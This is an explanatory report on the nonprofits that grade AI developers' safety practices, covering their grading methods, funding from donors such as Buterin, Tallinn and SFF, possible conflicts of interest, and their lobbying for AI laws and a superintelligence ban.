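# Who Funds the Organizations That Rate AI Developers' Safety, and What They Campaign For

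## Who rates AI developers' safety, and what independence means

AI safety ratings are published grades or scores for how carefully companies handle the dangers of the advanced AI models they build. A few nonprofits and individuals produce these ratings, mostly from documents the companies themselves have released. In this report, a rater is any organization or person that publishes such ratings, and a developer is a company that receives one.

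The best known rater is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It has issued four editions of its AI Safety Index since late 2024. SaferAI, a French risk management nonprofit, has scored developers' safety policies since 2024. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks whether developers keep their published promises, including a pledge at the May 2024 AI Seoul Summit to write down how they will manage severe risks. AI Lab Watch was the personal scorecard of researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who last updated it in September 2025.

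Donors fund most of the work of rating AI developers' safety, and some of the raters also campaign for tighter control of AI. Whether the funding or the campaigning could distort a grade depends largely on how the raters decide it.

### From indicators to a letter grade

The latest *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), published in July 2026, covers nine developers. FLI chose 37 indicators, each a specific practice or outcome, and sorted them into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Existential safety concerns a developer's plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

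A rater's views show most openly in its choice of criteria. FLI kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on how developers respond to safety incidents and on military use of their models. One of the older indicators records whether a developer has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, in which FLI called for a ban on building AI far beyond human ability until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for it. Another records whether the developer answered FLI's own questionnaire. Mistral, the French developer that finished last, told Axios that the method penalizes developers who release their models openly, since businesses that use such models can build in the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

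FLI's staff then gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026. They drew on technical reports, company policies, benchmark results and press investigations, and on April 20 they e-mailed the developers a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The staff organized their findings into grading sheets, which define each indicator, explain why it matters and describe what each developer has done.

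The reviewers are outside experts who assign grades based on those sheets, so whoever fills in the sheets has some influence over the result. The Future of Life Institute reports that it applied the same search rules and standards of evidence to every developer, but concedes that it cannot verify what developers claim and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Developers therefore also influence their own grades through what they choose to disclose.

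The Future of Life Institute (FLI) picked seven reviewers, most of them academics, and says it chose them for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". They volunteered their time, according to FLI's two-page summary of the results. A rater can also skew the outcome by its choice of reviewers, without changing any grades, and Axios wrote that several prominent members of the panel share significant concerns about advanced AI.

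Each reviewer gives each developer a letter grade in every domain within the reviewer's expertise. FLI sets no weights within a domain, so a reviewer who thinks whistleblower protection matters more than corporate structure can grade accordingly. FLI converts the letters to the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Existential safety, with four indicators, therefore counts for as much as information sharing, with ten. FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, which may free reviewers to be candid but prevents outsiders from checking whether one of them was consistently harsh on one developer.

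The table sets the results beside those of December 2025, from the Winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Developer | Summer 2026 | Score | Winter 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | 2.08 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | 1.10 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | 1.12 |
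| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | 0.98 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | 1.02 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not rated | |

OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C because its score slipped by 0.03 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 cutoff. One passage of the full report still calls the 2.28 a C+. If all seven reviewers graded OpenAI in some domain and one had marked it a full letter higher there, its overall score would have risen by about 0.02, roughly enough to restore the C+. Between the two editions, two reviewers also left the panel, one joined, and FLI added its two new indicators, so a change this small need not reflect anything OpenAI did. At the top, where 0.38 points separate Anthropic from OpenAI, the ranking is more reliable than the letter grades, but it is no more reliable in the middle, where Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.01.

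Publicity is the last stage, and it is much of the purpose of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) index. FLI describes the index as a way of "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards", and its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies. A rater also decides which findings lead the announcement and what its officers say about them. Tegmark said in the press release that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff", a much larger claim than a C+ or even an F can support, and one that newspaper readers may see before the grades.

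### SaferAI's percentages and AI Lab Watch's single author

SaferAI uses a narrower body of evidence and a finer scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governing the process.

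Some of SaferAI's earlier figures, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) reproduced in a grading sheet, show how the scores combine. Anthropic earned 50% for covering the risks known from the research literature and 10% for justifying its exclusion of some risks. The two criteria count equally, so they average 30%. That average counts for two fifths of the score for identifying risks, which counts for a quarter of the total. If Anthropic had also earned 50% for justifying its exclusions, its overall score would have risen by two percentage points.

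In the 2025 paper by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A developer that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would reach only 51%, so the low scores partly reflect a strict standard, which they call "an aspirational benchmark."

SaferAI's own researchers do the grading, with no outside panel. One scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. SaferAI publishes the quotation and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores. A reader who suspects that one developer was treated unfairly can check the evidence for a score and dispute it, which isn't possible with FLI's averaged and confidential grades.

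AI Lab Watch had no panel or colleagues to check its scores. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) called the project "unincorporated, unfunded, not affiliated with any orgs/people". Stein-Perlman listed actions that developers should take and judged how far each developer had taken them. After rebuilding the site in 2025, Stein-Perlman admitted in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* to not feeling "great about the numbers" and to seeing the scorecard mostly as a collection of information, while still considering the numbers much better than nothing. A reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean, which is a reasonable question for any of these raters. When one person chooses the criteria, gathers the evidence and does the grading, the scores depend on that person's judgment, but the rater also doesn't have to keep anyone else happy.

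Differences in method can reverse a ranking even when no rater is biased. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and FLI also ranks Google DeepMind above Meta. SaferAI looks only at what a framework commits a developer to, and it marks down phrases that let the developer decide later, which Google DeepMind's framework uses often. AI Lab Watch and FLI also give credit for safety research and for technical reports on models.

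Raters borrow from one another, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears. For the Summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) imported SaferAI's assessment into its safety frameworks domain and used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research in another domain. In 2026, FLI again used SaferAI's indicators and evidence but left all the scoring to its own reviewers. It also added newer work to the AI Lab Watch list. A gap or slant in SaferAI's evidence could therefore affect both SaferAI's and FLI's ratings.

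### Conflict of interest and three kinds of independence

The standard account of conflicts of interest comes from medicine. In a 1993 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson distinguished a professional's primary interest, such as a patient's health or the validity of research, from secondary interests, such as income. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions under which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgment about the primary one. A rater's primary interest is an accurate grade, and its secondary interests may include next year's budget, a law it wants passed, or its standing among friends and colleagues.

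In Thompson's account, a conflict of interest is a situation that exists whether or not it affects anyone's judgment, so pointing one out doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. Secondary interests, such as a doctor's need to earn a living or a rater's need to raise money, are usually legitimate. Thompson also thought that rules focus on money because it is easier to measure than other motives, not because it corrupts more. Rules that focus on money will tend to miss conflicts that come from conviction.

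Independence means freedom from influence on the grades, so a claim of independence is useful only if it specifies whose influence. The most familiar kind is independence from the rated company, which means the rater takes no money from the developer, owns no stake in it and does no work for it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked developers whether the outside testers who examine their models before release had financial or governance ties to the developer, or a material commercial dependency on it. Google DeepMind replied that it pays its testers but that the payment never depends on what they conclude. FLI still treats such payment as a constraint on independence. Raters can have similar ties. SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, and then rated it at 24%, third of the twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in a footnote. The tie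 does not show that 24% is too high, and anyone who doubts the score can check the published reasons for it.

Independence from donors is separate from independence from developers. A rater may refuse every developer's money and still rely on a donor who owns shares in one developer or dislikes the head of another. Independence from a cause is harder to define, because the influence comes from the rater's own beliefs. A rater that believes strict laws are needed has some reason to prefer grades that make the industry look reckless. But that belief may also be why it began rating developers, and it does not make the rater's evidence wrong.

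An invented case shows how a rater can have one of the three kinds of independence without the others. A nonprofit grades two developers, Alder and Birch, on ten equally weighted indicators, each worth from 0 to 4 points. It accepts nothing from either developer, but its largest donor owns shares in Alder. The nonprofit also campaigns for a law that would require outside audits, and one of its indicators is whether a developer supports such a law. Alder gets 4 points on that indicator because it does, while Birch gets 0. Across all ten indicators, Alder averages 3.0 and Birch 1.2.

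This rater is independent of the companies it rates, but it has two conflicts of interest, one through its donor and one through its cause. Without the audit indicator, Alder averages 2.9 and Birch 1.3, so the campaign widened the gap a little but did not decide the order. This calculation does not rule out that the rater favored Alder on the other nine indicators for the donor's sake. Checking for that would require knowing whether the donor saw drafts, or whether outsiders who grade the same evidence reach the same figure for Alder. The calculation also would not reveal whether the rater had marked both developers half a point too low on every indicator to build support for its audit law, since Alder would still lead Birch by the same margin.

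## Who pays for the ratings

The four raters differ widely in funding. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $46.2 million in 2025, nearly all of it from an endowment that began as one gift of cryptocurrency. Public records show roughly $700,000 in grants and pledges since 2022 for SaferAI, $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, and $31,000 for The Midas Project. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who helped create Skype, is the only known donor to all four, though his gifts to FLI are very small compared with its endowment.

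### FLI's early donors

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began as a small charity. It says on its *Finances* page that Elon Musk provided seed money for an academic grant program in AI safety shortly after its founding in 2014. The page gives no amount, but tax data in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show that all donors together gave FLI $13.0 million between 2014 and 2019, so whatever part of Musk's money passed through FLI's books can't have exceeded that. Musk gave the money years before he founded xAI, which got an F in FLI's latest index.

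InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, an entry on a website that profiles advocacy groups and their funders, lists the Musk Foundation, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Founders Pledge among FLI's donors. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry adds that, as of 2022, FLI had received $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving and careers to where they do the most good. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. SFF asks assessors to recommend grants, and donors, chiefly Tallinn, pay for them.

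The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists six payments to FLI in 2019 and 2020, totaling $640,000. The EA Forum's figure is lower because it comes from two announcements in 2020 and omits a $130,000 grant from 2019. Tallinn paid $377,000 of the total directly, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb paid $10,000. The other $253,000 came from SFF's own account, which SFF opened with money Tallinn had given to a different charity. SFF keeps that account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so the foundation's entry on InfluenceWatch's list of donors may partly be the same money under another name.

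Tallinn has also sat on FLI's board since the beginning. FLI now describes him as a past donor who votes as one of five directors.

### What the Buterin gift was worth

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI more than it had received from everyone else in its history. InfluenceWatch values the gift at $665.8 million. Politico first reported the gift's size in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon 2024), which also noted that FLI had only around two dozen employees.

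Buterin remembers a smaller sum, writing on X on March 13, 2026, that FLI "managed to cash out something like $500M," according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, which quoted the post. The developers of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke, had sent him a huge quantity of their tokens unasked. According to MEXC, he sold some and split the rest between a Covid relief fund in India and FLI. He was surprised by how much FLI raised, because so few people were buying Shiba Inu that he had expected $10 million to $25 million at most.

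Both figures can be right. A charity records a donated asset at its market price on the day it arrives. A thinly traded token can be sold at that price only in small amounts, because large sales push the price down. FLI's tax return for 2021 shows $670.5 million in contributions and a loss of $123.6 million on the sale of assets. If the whole loss came from Buterin's tokens, the gift was worth about $542 million after those sales. In 2022 FLI lost another $90.0 million on sales, which would reduce the figure to $452 million.

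Buterin's rough estimate of $500 million lies between the two figures. Which is right depends on what FLI sold in 2022, which ProPublica's summary doesn't show. If FLI was still selling tokens, the second loss should be counted. If it was selling shares and bonds bought with the proceeds, the loss came from ordinary investing in a year when both markets fell, and the gift was worth closer to $542 million. Either way, $665.8 million is a book value, and FLI never had that much to spend.

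### Where the endowment sits

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began 2022 with $537.1 million and ended the year with $11.6 million, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*. It granted $372.7 million to other charities and lost $150.8 million on its investments, including those it had not yet sold.

Some of that money appears to have gone to two related foundations. The Lightcone Foundation started 2022 with nothing and ended it with $147.7 million, according to Siviq, a database of nonprofit tax filings. Its stated purpose is to support FLI's sister organization, the Future of Life Foundation, which held another $25.0 million at the end of that year, also according to Siviq. Siviq's summaries don't list either foundation's donors, but the dates and FLI's later accounts are consistent with a transfer from FLI. If FLI was the source of both balances, about $200 million of its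 2022 grants went elsewhere.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) received most of its 2023 and 2024 income as investments, not cash. Its *Audited Financial Statements* record $21,136,620 in contributions for 2024, of which $21,050,000 was investments, leaving $86,620. That is close to the $85,000 that FLI reported as its 2024 income from individual and new donors on an earlier version of its finances page. FLI also said there that the endowment had covered the rest of its spending, so the investments were almost certainly the endowment, paid in as a gift. Subtracting investments from the 2023 contributions leaves $624,714, exactly the income that InfluenceWatch gives for that year, and one person donated $600,000 of it.

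FLI lobbies in Germany, so it has an entry in the parliament's register of lobbyists, which identifies its main donor. In the June 2026 entry, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), FLI reported between €38.49 million and €38.50 million in gifts for 2025. The Lightcone Foundation gave at least €38.46 million of that, or 99.9%, with no restrictions on its use. All other donors combined gave between €20,000 and €40,000.

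FLI's finances page doesn't name the Lightcone Foundation and refers only to "our funds functioning as an endowment." The German register has become more informative over time. An entry from July 2023, Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023), has a label showing that FLI declined to provide some of the information.

The table combines the tax returns, FLI's accounts and the German register. Amounts are in millions of dollars except where marked.

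| Year | Gifts received | Total spending | Grants to others | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 670.5 | 16.1 | not broken out | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | 379.0 | 372.7 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 16.3 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 17.4 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | €38.5 million | 46.2 | 26.7 | not broken out |

FLI has one of the most secure incomes of any group in the field, although its own tax returns, which show $1.2 million in the bank at the end of 2023, make it look as if it lives from year to year. FLI argues that this security protects its independence. That is a good argument as far as Buterin is concerned, because he attached no conditions, has no role in FLI's decisions and cannot take the money back. It is weaker for the Lightcone Foundation, since whoever controls the foundation could give FLI less next year. FLI's independence from donors therefore depends mostly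 on how this sister organization is governed, and much less on Buterin or the general public.

### What FLI spends and what it refuses

FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other organizations. The remaining $19.5 million went to its own work, nearly double the $10.1 million in 2024. It spent $6.5 million on contractors and professional fees, $5.8 million on media and outreach, and $5.0 million on staff. Media and outreach spending grew fastest, from $1.9 million in 2024.

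None of these categories lists the AI Safety Index separately. The index is probably a minor expense for an organization of this size, because its reviewers are volunteers and a small staff can gather the evidence. FLI could pay for it many times over with the money it already has, which none of the other raters could do.

FLI also funds other groups through SFF, giving about $1.5 million in a 2023 round and $1.0 million in a 2024 round on security hardware for AI chips. A rater that makes grants on this scale can end up funding the institutions where its reviewers work.

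FLI accepts no money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. It names Anthropic and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI. The rule is clear, and the 2025 figures leave almost no room for exceptions. But it applies to companies and does not mention individuals who own shares in them, and some major donors to AI safety own shares in Anthropic.

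### How SFF turns opinions into grants

The other three raters have no endowment, and their largest grants on public record all came through SFF. How SFF allocates grants therefore has some effect on what their donors can ask of them.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve assessors and one donor, Tallinn. Six assessors worked on the main track, three on a smaller track for projects concerned with fairness, and three on another for projects concerned with freedom. Three of the twelve chose to remain anonymous.

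Each assessor estimated a marginal utility function for each applicant, meaning how much good every additional dollar would do. For example, the first $100,000 might let a small rater hire its only full-time researcher, while the third $100,000 might pay for a nicer website. The assessors discussed their estimates and revised them during the round.

Tallinn drew similar curves for the assessors, expressing how valuable it would be to let each one direct another dollar. Software then combined the two sets of curves, simulated many ways of dividing the money among the assessors, and calculated what each would fund. An applicant's grant was the sum of these amounts, plus what a simulated "average" assessor would have given. Tallinn could then adjust the results and remains free to make grants the process did not recommend.

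Because the amounts are added up, an applicant doesn't need broad approval. SFF says it designed the system to favor projects that at least one assessor is excited about. In 2025, for example, SFF recommended $311,000 for SaferAI, with $307,000 coming from the three freedom-track assessors and $4,000 from the fairness-track assessors. The six main-track assessors recommended nothing, and the simulated average was also zero. AI Lab Watch had wider support, with $276,000 from the main track and $94,000 from the freedom track.

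This arrangement puts some distance between Tallinn and the raters, because an applicant has to impress an assessor and the assessors change regularly. But Tallinn still decides how much weight each assessor carries and has the final say on the amounts. A rater's budget for the year can also depend on one or two assessors whose names may not be public.

SFF can pay a "speculation grant" before the assessors have finished and then deduct it from the final amount. It also offers matching pledges, which a donor pays only if the recipient raises other funds. Applicants who chose to take part of their money this way got a boost in the calculation. SFF says one aim of the pledges is to make recipients more independent of SFF.

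SFF recommended $34.3 million in the 2025 round, 2% of it for the two raters. All of SFF's grants to the four raters have been for general support, which the recipient can spend on any of its work. No donor has therefore bought a particular scorecard through SFF, and nobody outside SaferAI can tell how much of its SFF money pays for ratings rather than its work on technical standards and European policy.

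### SaferAI's partly confidential donors

SFF recommended $214,000 for SaferAI in the second half of 2022, $95,000 in 2024, and $200,000 in 2025, along with a matching pledge of up to $111,000. The pledge matched outside donations dollar for dollar through December 31, 2025, but SFF's grant list doesn't show how much of the match SaferAI received. SaferAI's total from SFF is therefore between $509,000 and $620,000.

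Another grant came through Manifund, a website where people with a grant budget choose projects and explain their choices in public. One of them, Adam Gleave, had about $125,000 left and gave most of it to SaferAI. The grant was roughly a quarter of Gleave's entire Manifund budget. Gleave praised SaferAI as a reputable source on risk management but worried that its inexperienced leaders had taken on too many projects at once. Gleave declared no significant relationship with anyone there, beyond chatting with its founder, Siméon Campos, at conferences about twice a year.

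According to the same grant page, SaferAI cannot publish a detailed list of its funders for "various reasons", which the page does not specify. SaferAI disclosed only that it has several institutional and private funders "from the wider AI safety space" and that it might provide more detail in private.

Most of SaferAI's budget has probably come from donors whom the public cannot identify. SFF's firm grants averaged about $127,000 a year from 2022 to 2025. The Manifund page names six senior staff, including heads of research, policy, standards and product, and SaferAI was seeking more than €2 million in further funding. Some senior staff worked part-time, and Campos drew no salary and lived on other grants, but $127,000 a year would still not come close to paying for such a team.

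Secondary reports name Coefficient Giving as one of SaferAI's undisclosed donors. This is plausible because Coefficient Giving funds much of the field, but it is unconfirmed without a grant record. Nothing suggests that the undisclosed donors include a developer, but readers have to take this on trust, whereas they can check the reasons SaferAI publishes for its scores.

### AI Lab Watch and The Midas Project

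Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024 without funding. In 2025, SFF recommended $371,000 for it, more than for SaferAI. The money was to go through Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that hosts small projects. This is a different organization from the Lightcone Foundation behind FLI.

Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, so SFF may not have paid the full grant. SFF had already awarded $170,000 of it in advance, as a speculation grant. In the announcement, SFF reported that only about $50,000 of such advances, across all applicants, was still unpaid, excluding matching pledges, and AI Lab Watch had no matching pledge. SFF must therefore have paid AI Lab Watch at least $120,000 by then, and probably all $170,000. It is less clear whether SFF paid the remaining $201,000. SFF still lists the full $371,000 among its recommendations, but the list has no payment dates,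 and SFF cautions that some recommendations never become grants.

The Midas Project is the poorest of the four. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, described its finances in a late 2024 funding appeal, Manifund's *The Midas Project*. The group had started that summer on less than $25,000, mostly from individual donors, and by then had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants. Its largest institutional grant was $31,000 from SFF, about a fifth of what it had requested. Johnston, the only full-time employee, was trying to raise the other $119,000.

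According to Johnston, The Midas Project had trouble finding money because some institutional funders said its adversarial work exposed them to legal and reputational risk. A group that publicly accuses companies of breaking their promises may attract lawsuits and annoy people a large foundation wants to stay on good terms with. Small donations from individuals were therefore especially important to The Midas Project. Johnston also conceded that the group's first campaign had a weak record and that its work might turn staff at AI companies against safety concerns.

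The Midas Project says on its fundraising page (*The Midas Project*) that it takes no direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors or from their leaders, and that it may decline any gift that could reasonably compromise its editorial independence. FLI's rule also covers companies but doesn't mention their executives. The Midas Project's page names only a few small donors, so outsiders cannot check the rule against a full list.

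American law requires little financial disclosure from groups this small. According to ProPublica, charities must file a full tax return if they have at least $200,000 in revenue or $500,000 in assets. Smaller ones can file a shorter form, and those with revenue below $50,000 need only notify the tax authorities that they still exist. Even the public version of a full return generally omits donors' names. What supporters can learn about a small rater's money therefore depends mostly on what the rater chooses to publish.

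### The large grantmakers

The raters' grants are a small share of AI safety funding, which is growing quickly. By rough estimates from public grant lists, Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give about $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed around $60 million in 2025 and was on course to direct several times that in 2026. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million in 2025 and planned to give $100 million in 2026. SFF expects to distribute $63.6 million from its main 2026 round, compared with $34.9 million in 2025.

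Very little of this money can be shown to reach the raters. The only documented funding from Coefficient Giving is the $1.9 million that FLI had received by 2022, less than half of one percent of what FLI raised from Buterin's tokens. Only the secondary reports link SaferAI to Coefficient Giving, and no grants from Coefficient Giving to AI Lab Watch or The Midas Project are documented. None of the four raters appears among the main-round grants that SFF lists for 2026.

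Moskovitz paid for many of the grants on that 2026 list alongside Tallinn, the first time he appears as a donor in SFF's records. A group could once have approached Coefficient Giving and SFF as two separate sources, but the same two people may now fund both SFF's recommendations and much of the rest of the field. If one of them disliked a rating, a small rater would have fewer other funders to approach.

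Less adversarial work can attract much more money. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI but does not grade developers' safety, lists every donation of $70,000 or more, with its date, on its *Funders* page. The largest recent one, a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, is more than thirteen times the total SFF has ever recommended for the four raters. Epoch AI also takes most of its money from large AI safety donors and still publishes who they are. SaferAI may have promised its donors confidentiality, but Epoch AI's example shows that groups can work in this field without doing so.

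The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a newer source of money that could test the raters' funding rules. It made no AI safety grants in 2025 but may give around $250 million in 2026 toward making society more resilient to AI. The foundation is legally a charity, but its wealth rises and falls with that of OpenAI, which FLI and SaferAI both grade. FLI's rule excludes money from AI companies, and The Midas Project's excludes money from companies and their leaders. Neither rule mentions a foundation of this kind, though The Midas Project has reserved the right to refuse any gift that looks compromising.

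| Rater | Main known donors | Share of budget | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Vitalik Buterin (about $500 million realized), with the Lightcone Foundation as the current payer; earlier, Elon Musk, Open Philanthropy ($1.9 million) and SFF ($640,000) | Lightcone Foundation: 99.9% of gifts in 2025 | What the AI Safety Index costs |
| SaferAI | SFF ($509,000, plus up to $111,000 in matching funds); Adam Gleave through Manifund (most of $125,000) | Unknown, but probably a minority | The other institutional and private funders; whether Coefficient Giving is one |
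| AI Lab Watch | SFF ($371,000 recommended) | Only known funding | Whether SFF paid the last $201,000 |
| The Midas Project | Individual donors; SFF ($31,000) | Unknown; SFF was the largest institutional donor in late 2024 | Who most of the individual donors are; its budget and larger donors since 2024 |

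## What the raters campaign for

The four raters want different things from governments and companies, and only one has much money to spend on campaigning. SaferAI helps write technical standards. The Midas Project puts public pressure on individual companies. AI Lab Watch has no known campaign. FLI has lobbied for particular laws in Europe and the United States, and since October 2025 it has sought a ban on superintelligence.

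### SaferAI and the writing of standards

Laws often set a broad duty, such as managing serious risks, and leave the details to technical standards. Whoever drafts the standards therefore influences what the law requires in practice. SaferAI does much of its policy work on these details. According to its grant page on Manifund, it has helped draft the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how companies can comply with the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks). The page also lists its participation in a consortium run by the American standards agency NIST and in an OECD task force on the Hiroshima Process, the G7's voluntary scheme for advanced AI.

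SaferAI hired staff to work on standards and policy. Its head of standards, James Gealy, was an engineer in the aviation industry, and its head of policy, Chloé Touzet, spent five years as a researcher at the OECD. SaferAI advises policymakers directly.

SaferAI grades companies on much the same ideas about risk management that it brings to standards bodies. Low grades support its case for detailed rules, and people tend to think well of standards they help write. But developers can also use SaferAI's scores as an early warning of what regulators may soon expect. Drafting standards is contested work. The grant page mentions "significant lobbying efforts from AI companies" against safety standards that civil society groups propose, and SaferAI grades some of the largest AI companies.

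Neither SaferAI nor The Midas Project appears among the organizations that signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, FLI's main policy platform of 2026.

### The Midas Project's targets and AI Lab Watch's worry

The Midas Project campaigns against companies by name. It started in 2024 by pressing Cognition, the startup behind the coding agent Devin, to publish a safety policy. OpenAI has since become its main target. In June 2025 The Midas Project and another watchdog, the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of concerns about the company's leadership and governance. That August The Midas Project organized an open letter asking OpenAI to explain how a planned corporate restructuring would affect its duties to the public. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law, by releasing a coding model without the safeguards that OpenAI's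 own safety framework required. OpenAI denied this.

These campaigns ask companies to disclose more, keep their promises and obey existing law. None asks a company to stop building AI. But The Midas Project's ratings are hard to separate from its campaigns, because a finding that a company broke a promise is also the campaign's message. Outsiders can usually check such a finding by comparing the promise with what the company did, which is the project's best protection.

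AI Lab Watch had a point of view but no campaign. Stein-Perlman started it out of worry that powerful future AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably permanent), and chose which company actions earned points based on that worry. A reader who thinks such a catastrophe very unlikely will therefore consider the scorecard aimed at the wrong problem. But Stein-Perlman was not trying to pass a bill or pay for advertising, so low scores would not have helped with either.

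### FLI's lobbying for particular laws

FLI's longest effort in Europe concerned the EU AI Act. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, regulated AI mainly by its use, with strict rules for uses such as screening job applicants. A company that built a general-purpose model and left the uses to its customers would have escaped most of the rules. FLI wanted to close that gap. In *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister), it gave its aim as the regulation of general-purpose AI models.

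It largely succeeded. The final act, which came into force in August 2024, places duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Politico reported, according to the Armenian news site NEWS.am, that FLI had influenced some of the act's most controversial parts and that Google and Microsoft had been on the losing side. Some of Politico's interviewees worried that FLI was drawing attention away from more pressing threats to unlikely ones, but most agreed that it had been effective. In FLI's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), its leaders describe the act as a milestone "that we helped shape through years of dedicated policy work."

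FLI then sought changes to the Code of Practice, which SaferAI also worked on. In the Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025), FLI asked that the code require testing by qualified and independent third parties. Under such a rule, a developer could no longer rely only on its own tests before releasing a model.

In the United States, FLI campaigned mainly for SB 1047 in 2024, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans, submit to outside audits and keep the ability to shut their models down. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. FLI also campaigned with other groups that year to ban deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. FLI wanted to make everyone in the supply chain liable, from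 the developer of the model to the person who uses it.

FLI has also sought a treaty on autonomous weapons for years. In its June 2026 entry in the Bundestag register, it asks Germany to open negotiations on a treaty that would ban weapons operating outside meaningful human control and set limits on all other autonomous weapons. This is now the only specific proposal in the entry.

### From a six-month pause to a ban

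FLI made its best-known demand in an open letter published on March 22, 2023. It called on all AI labs to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. FLI wanted the labs to use the time to agree on shared safety rules, audited by outside experts, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no major lab paused.

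FLI released its first AI Safety Index more than a year and a half after it called for a pause, so its campaign can't have grown out of the grades. FLI had already concluded that the leading developers were moving too fast, and it went on to grade several of the companies it had asked to stop.

On October 22, 2025, FLI replaced its call for a temporary pause with the Superintelligence Statement, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably. FLI recruited signers from far outside the usual AI safety circles. They included Prince Harry, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the conservative activist Steve Bannon, according to *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026).

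The ban proposed in 2025 covers less than the pause proposed in the 2023 letter but could last much longer. A pause on everything above GPT-4 would have stopped the main work of every leading lab, but only for six months. The 2025 ban would let companies keep improving their models until they approached superintelligence, then stop them for as long as either condition remained unmet. It would also be hard to apply, because someone would have to decide which training run came too close to superintelligence, and the statement is only a few lines long.

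FLI has since focused on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, which it expects to lead to superintelligence. When world leaders at the United Nations called for a slower pace in September 2026, FLI's chief executive, Aguirre (2026), welcomed the calls in *Statement* but said that the urgency required practical solutions. Four days later, FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel, urged pressure on AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, which would affect the leading developers' current work.

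### The 2026 campaigns

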